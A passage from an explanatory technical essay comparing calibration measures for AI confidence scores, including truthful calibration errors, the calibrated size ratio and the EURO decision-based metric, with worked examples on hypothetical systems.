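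A longer test does not make this difference easier to detect, because the difference shrinks at the same rate as the random variation between tests. With 1,000 questions, A's error has a standard deviation of about 0.0003 across tests, five times the average difference between A's error and C's. The ordinary Brier score separates the two systems easily. On 1,000 random questions, A's score is worse than C's by 0.06 on average, with a standard error of 0.005.

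The two-bin error also ranks A above E on any test with more than about 100 questions. That order is correct for calibration, since A is perfectly calibrated and E is not, but wrong for per-input probabilities. A truthful calibration measure does not reward replacing system C's confidences with A's 0.7, but it also gives a developer little reason to turn A into C.

### Several labels and repeated feedback

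*Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to classifiers with several labels. The extended method calculates a squared binned error for each label and averages the results. The bins may depend on the predictions but not on the outcomes.

The same method fails for top-answer calibration because the classifier decides which label to put first. An honest confidence of q contributes q(1 − q) to the chance part of the error, so a system can lower its error by choosing an answer that is almost certainly wrong and giving it a low confidence. Lu and colleagues correct this by adding the share of wrong answers, divided by the number of questions, to the error. Each question's contribution is then proportional to 1 − q², as in the combined score above, and choosing the most likely answer is again the best policy. The correction shrinks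 to zero as the test gets longer, so it does not affect the calibration measurement in the long run.

Changing the number of bins can reverse the ranking of networks by calibration error. This did not happen when truthful measures were tested with 5 and 2,000 bins on networks saved at different stages of training on CIFAR-100. The better networks had lower truthful errors with both numbers of bins.

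The ranking is stable because, for perfectly calibrated classifiers, the expected label-by-label error is the Brier score multiplied by a constant, whatever the number of bins. Ranking by this error therefore gives the same order as ranking by Brier score, which needs no bins. If classifiers are not perfectly calibrated, the number of bins can still affect the result, so the guarantee is only approximate for real networks.

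Some kinds of test cannot be exactly truthful. In *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026) consider forecasters who learn each outcome before making the next forecast. Suppose the first half of the events are fair coin tosses and the second half are certain to happen. In the rare case that every toss comes up tails, an honest forecaster's 50% forecasts have all been wrong in the same direction. By continuing to say 50% for the certain events, the forecaster can make the record look perfectly calibrated. If the test is long enough, a measure that depends only on how often each forecast came true must give this record a better score than the honest one. Gokul and colleagues prove a similar result for measures that also use the order of events.

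However, some measures make the possible gain from lying shrink almost exponentially with the length of the test, by ignoring small errors that chance could explain and adding a little of the Brier score. Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, found a larger conflict with honesty for measures that also limit how much users can lose by trusting the forecasts. Any such measure that gives a low error to honest forecasts of fair coins must heavily penalise honest forecasts on some other sequences. The conflict mostly disappears if the true probabilities contain a little random noise. These results matter for forecasting tournaments with regular feedback, but a benchmark that collects all its answers before marking them can use the two-bin error.

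### The calibrated size ratio

ECE treats an error of five percentage points the same at 55% confidence and at 95%. Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, argue that the second error is much more dangerous, because the system states a 5% chance of being wrong when the real chance is 10%. Their calibrated size ratio gives each wrong answer a weight of 1 / (1 − c), adds up the weights and divides by the number of answers:

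ratio = (1 / N) · Σ 1 / (1 − c), summed over the wrong answers.

If a system is perfectly calibrated, the expected ratio of actual to predicted errors is 1. A higher ratio indicates overconfidence. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers at 99.9% confidence and 10 are wrong, instead of the predicted one. Its ECE is only 0.009, but its ratio is 10. If it had stated 60% confidence and 409 answers were wrong instead of the predicted 400, its ECE would also be 0.009, but its ratio would be 1.02.

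Martin-Maroto and colleagues tested the ratio on simulated confidences, and it reliably detected most kinds of overconfidence. They then applied it to a standard decision-tree method on 15 data sets. The last two columns give the number of data sets where the ratio was above 1 by more than chance would usually explain.

| Confidence | More than one standard deviation above 1 | More than three standard deviations above 1 |
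|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| After isotonic regression | 11 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| After Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve | 3 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

Isotonic regression did badly because it can assign a confidence of exactly 1 to a group of answers that were all correct in the data used to fit it. One later mistake in that group makes the ratio enormous. ECE can hide this danger, but the ratio is so sensitive to it that one or two answers can determine the result. The ratio is also undefined at a confidence of exactly 1, which rules out systems B and C even though their full confidence is justified.

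A more serious objection is that errors can cancel in the ratio. System E is overconfident on the tosses, but its ratio is 0.67 because it never gets a sum wrong, and correct answers add nothing to the ratio, whatever their confidence. A system that stated 0.2 on the sums and 0.7 on the tosses would have a ratio of exactly 1 despite an ECE of 0.44.

Martin-Maroto and colleagues recommend reporting a second number, confidence-weighted accuracy, which is the share of all stated confidence that belongs to correct answers. It is 0.70 for system A and 0.79 for system C, and would be 0.58 for the system that states 0.2 and 0.7. But this measure is not proper. Stating 0.99 on sums and 0.01 on tosses would raise it to 0.99, and the size ratio would be 0.30, which would not indicate overconfidence. Yet the Brier score of those confidences is 0.29, which is worse than system A's. Confidence-weighted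 accuracy and the size ratio can warn of dangerous overconfidence, but a benchmark should not rank systems by them.

### EURO

*The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) evaluates confidence scores by how well they guide the decision to accept or reject an answer. In its measure, EURO ("expected utility renormalized by the oracle"), a user accepts answers with confidence above a threshold t, which is higher when accepting a wrong answer would do more harm. Each correct answer the user accepts is worth 1 − t, and each wrong answer the user rejects is worth t. EURO divides the total by what the user would get by accepting every correct answer and rejecting every wrong one.

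At t = 0.6, a user of system A accepts everything and gets 0.4 × 700 = 280. A user of system C accepts only the sums and gets 0.4 × 400 + 0.6 × 300 = 340. The maximum is 0.4 × 700 + 0.6 × 300 = 460, so EURO is 0.61 for A and 0.74 for C. System E also gets 0.74, because its errors do not change any decision at this threshold. AUC-EURO averages EURO over all thresholds from 0 to 1.

Subramani and colleagues used it to compare sources of confidence for six language models. One task was to call software tools with the right inputs. The table gives average results, with a smoothed version of ECE.

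| Source of confidence | Smoothed ECE | AUC-EURO |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the model's text | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| The same after binned recalibration | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Base rate | 0.001 | 0.78 |
| Classifier using the model's internal activity | 0.06 | 0.88 |

An evaluator who used ECE would have chosen the base rate. The classifier scored best on AUC-EURO, by which recalibrating the text probabilities was barely more useful to users than the base rate. On a third task, summarising scientific papers, the classifier barely outperformed recalibration (0.78 against 0.77).

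Separate results for each level of risk can be more informative than the average. On MMLU, the text probabilities scored 0.90 at low thresholds, close to the best classifier's 0.91. At high thresholds they scored 0.54, compared with 0.80 for the best classifier. A developer choosing a system for decisions where errors are serious would want the comparison at high thresholds.

AUC-EURO has a confusing scale, though. A base-rate forecaster gets 0.75 if half the answers are correct, 0.77 if 70% are and 0.90 if 95% are. A score of 0.90 can therefore mean that the confidence contains no information about which answers are right. Subramani and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing sources of confidence only on the same answers, but a public leaderboard would need to show the base-rate result beside each score.

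AUC-EURO is also similar to the Brier score. Both add up users' losses over all thresholds, but AUC-EURO divides the loss at each threshold by the maximum gain there. At 70% accuracy, this gives thresholds near 1 about 2.3 times as much weight as thresholds near 0. This weighting may suit some uses, but it gives evaluators no new information about q(x).

### What a combined criterion can certify

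A reasonable benchmark would rank systems by the Brier score plus the share of wrong answers, and publish accuracy and the skill score against several baselines. It would report calibration separately, both overall and within groups, because users who act on the stated probabilities need them to be calibrated. It could add EURO at the thresholds that matter for a particular use.

Good results would show that, on questions like those in the test, the confidences predict correctness better than the baselines do. If two systems give the same answers and the test is long enough, the results would also show which system's confidences are closer to q(x). Systems C and E differ by only 0.0025 in expected Brier score, so the test would need about 2,000 questions for that difference to reach three standard errors.

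The expected Brier score is also an upper limit on the average squared gap between confidence and q(x), because the part of the score due to chance is never negative. An expected score of 0.01 therefore means that the typical gap is at most 0.1. This limit is useful for systems that are nearly always right and give low confidence when they are wrong. For system C, it limits the typical gap only to 0.39, although the system's confidences are exactly right. If a system gives a confidence of 0.7 on every question and scores 0.21, the typical gap could be anything from 0 to 0.46.

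To narrow that range, a benchmark needs questions with known probabilities, such as simulated cases, or questions that can produce two independent outcomes. It could use these to estimate the first row of the table directly. The estimate would apply only to questions of that kind, and a system might do worse on questions that have only one outcome. The estimate would also be an average, and even an average squared gap of 0.0001 allows a system to be wrong by 50 percentage points on one input in 2,500.
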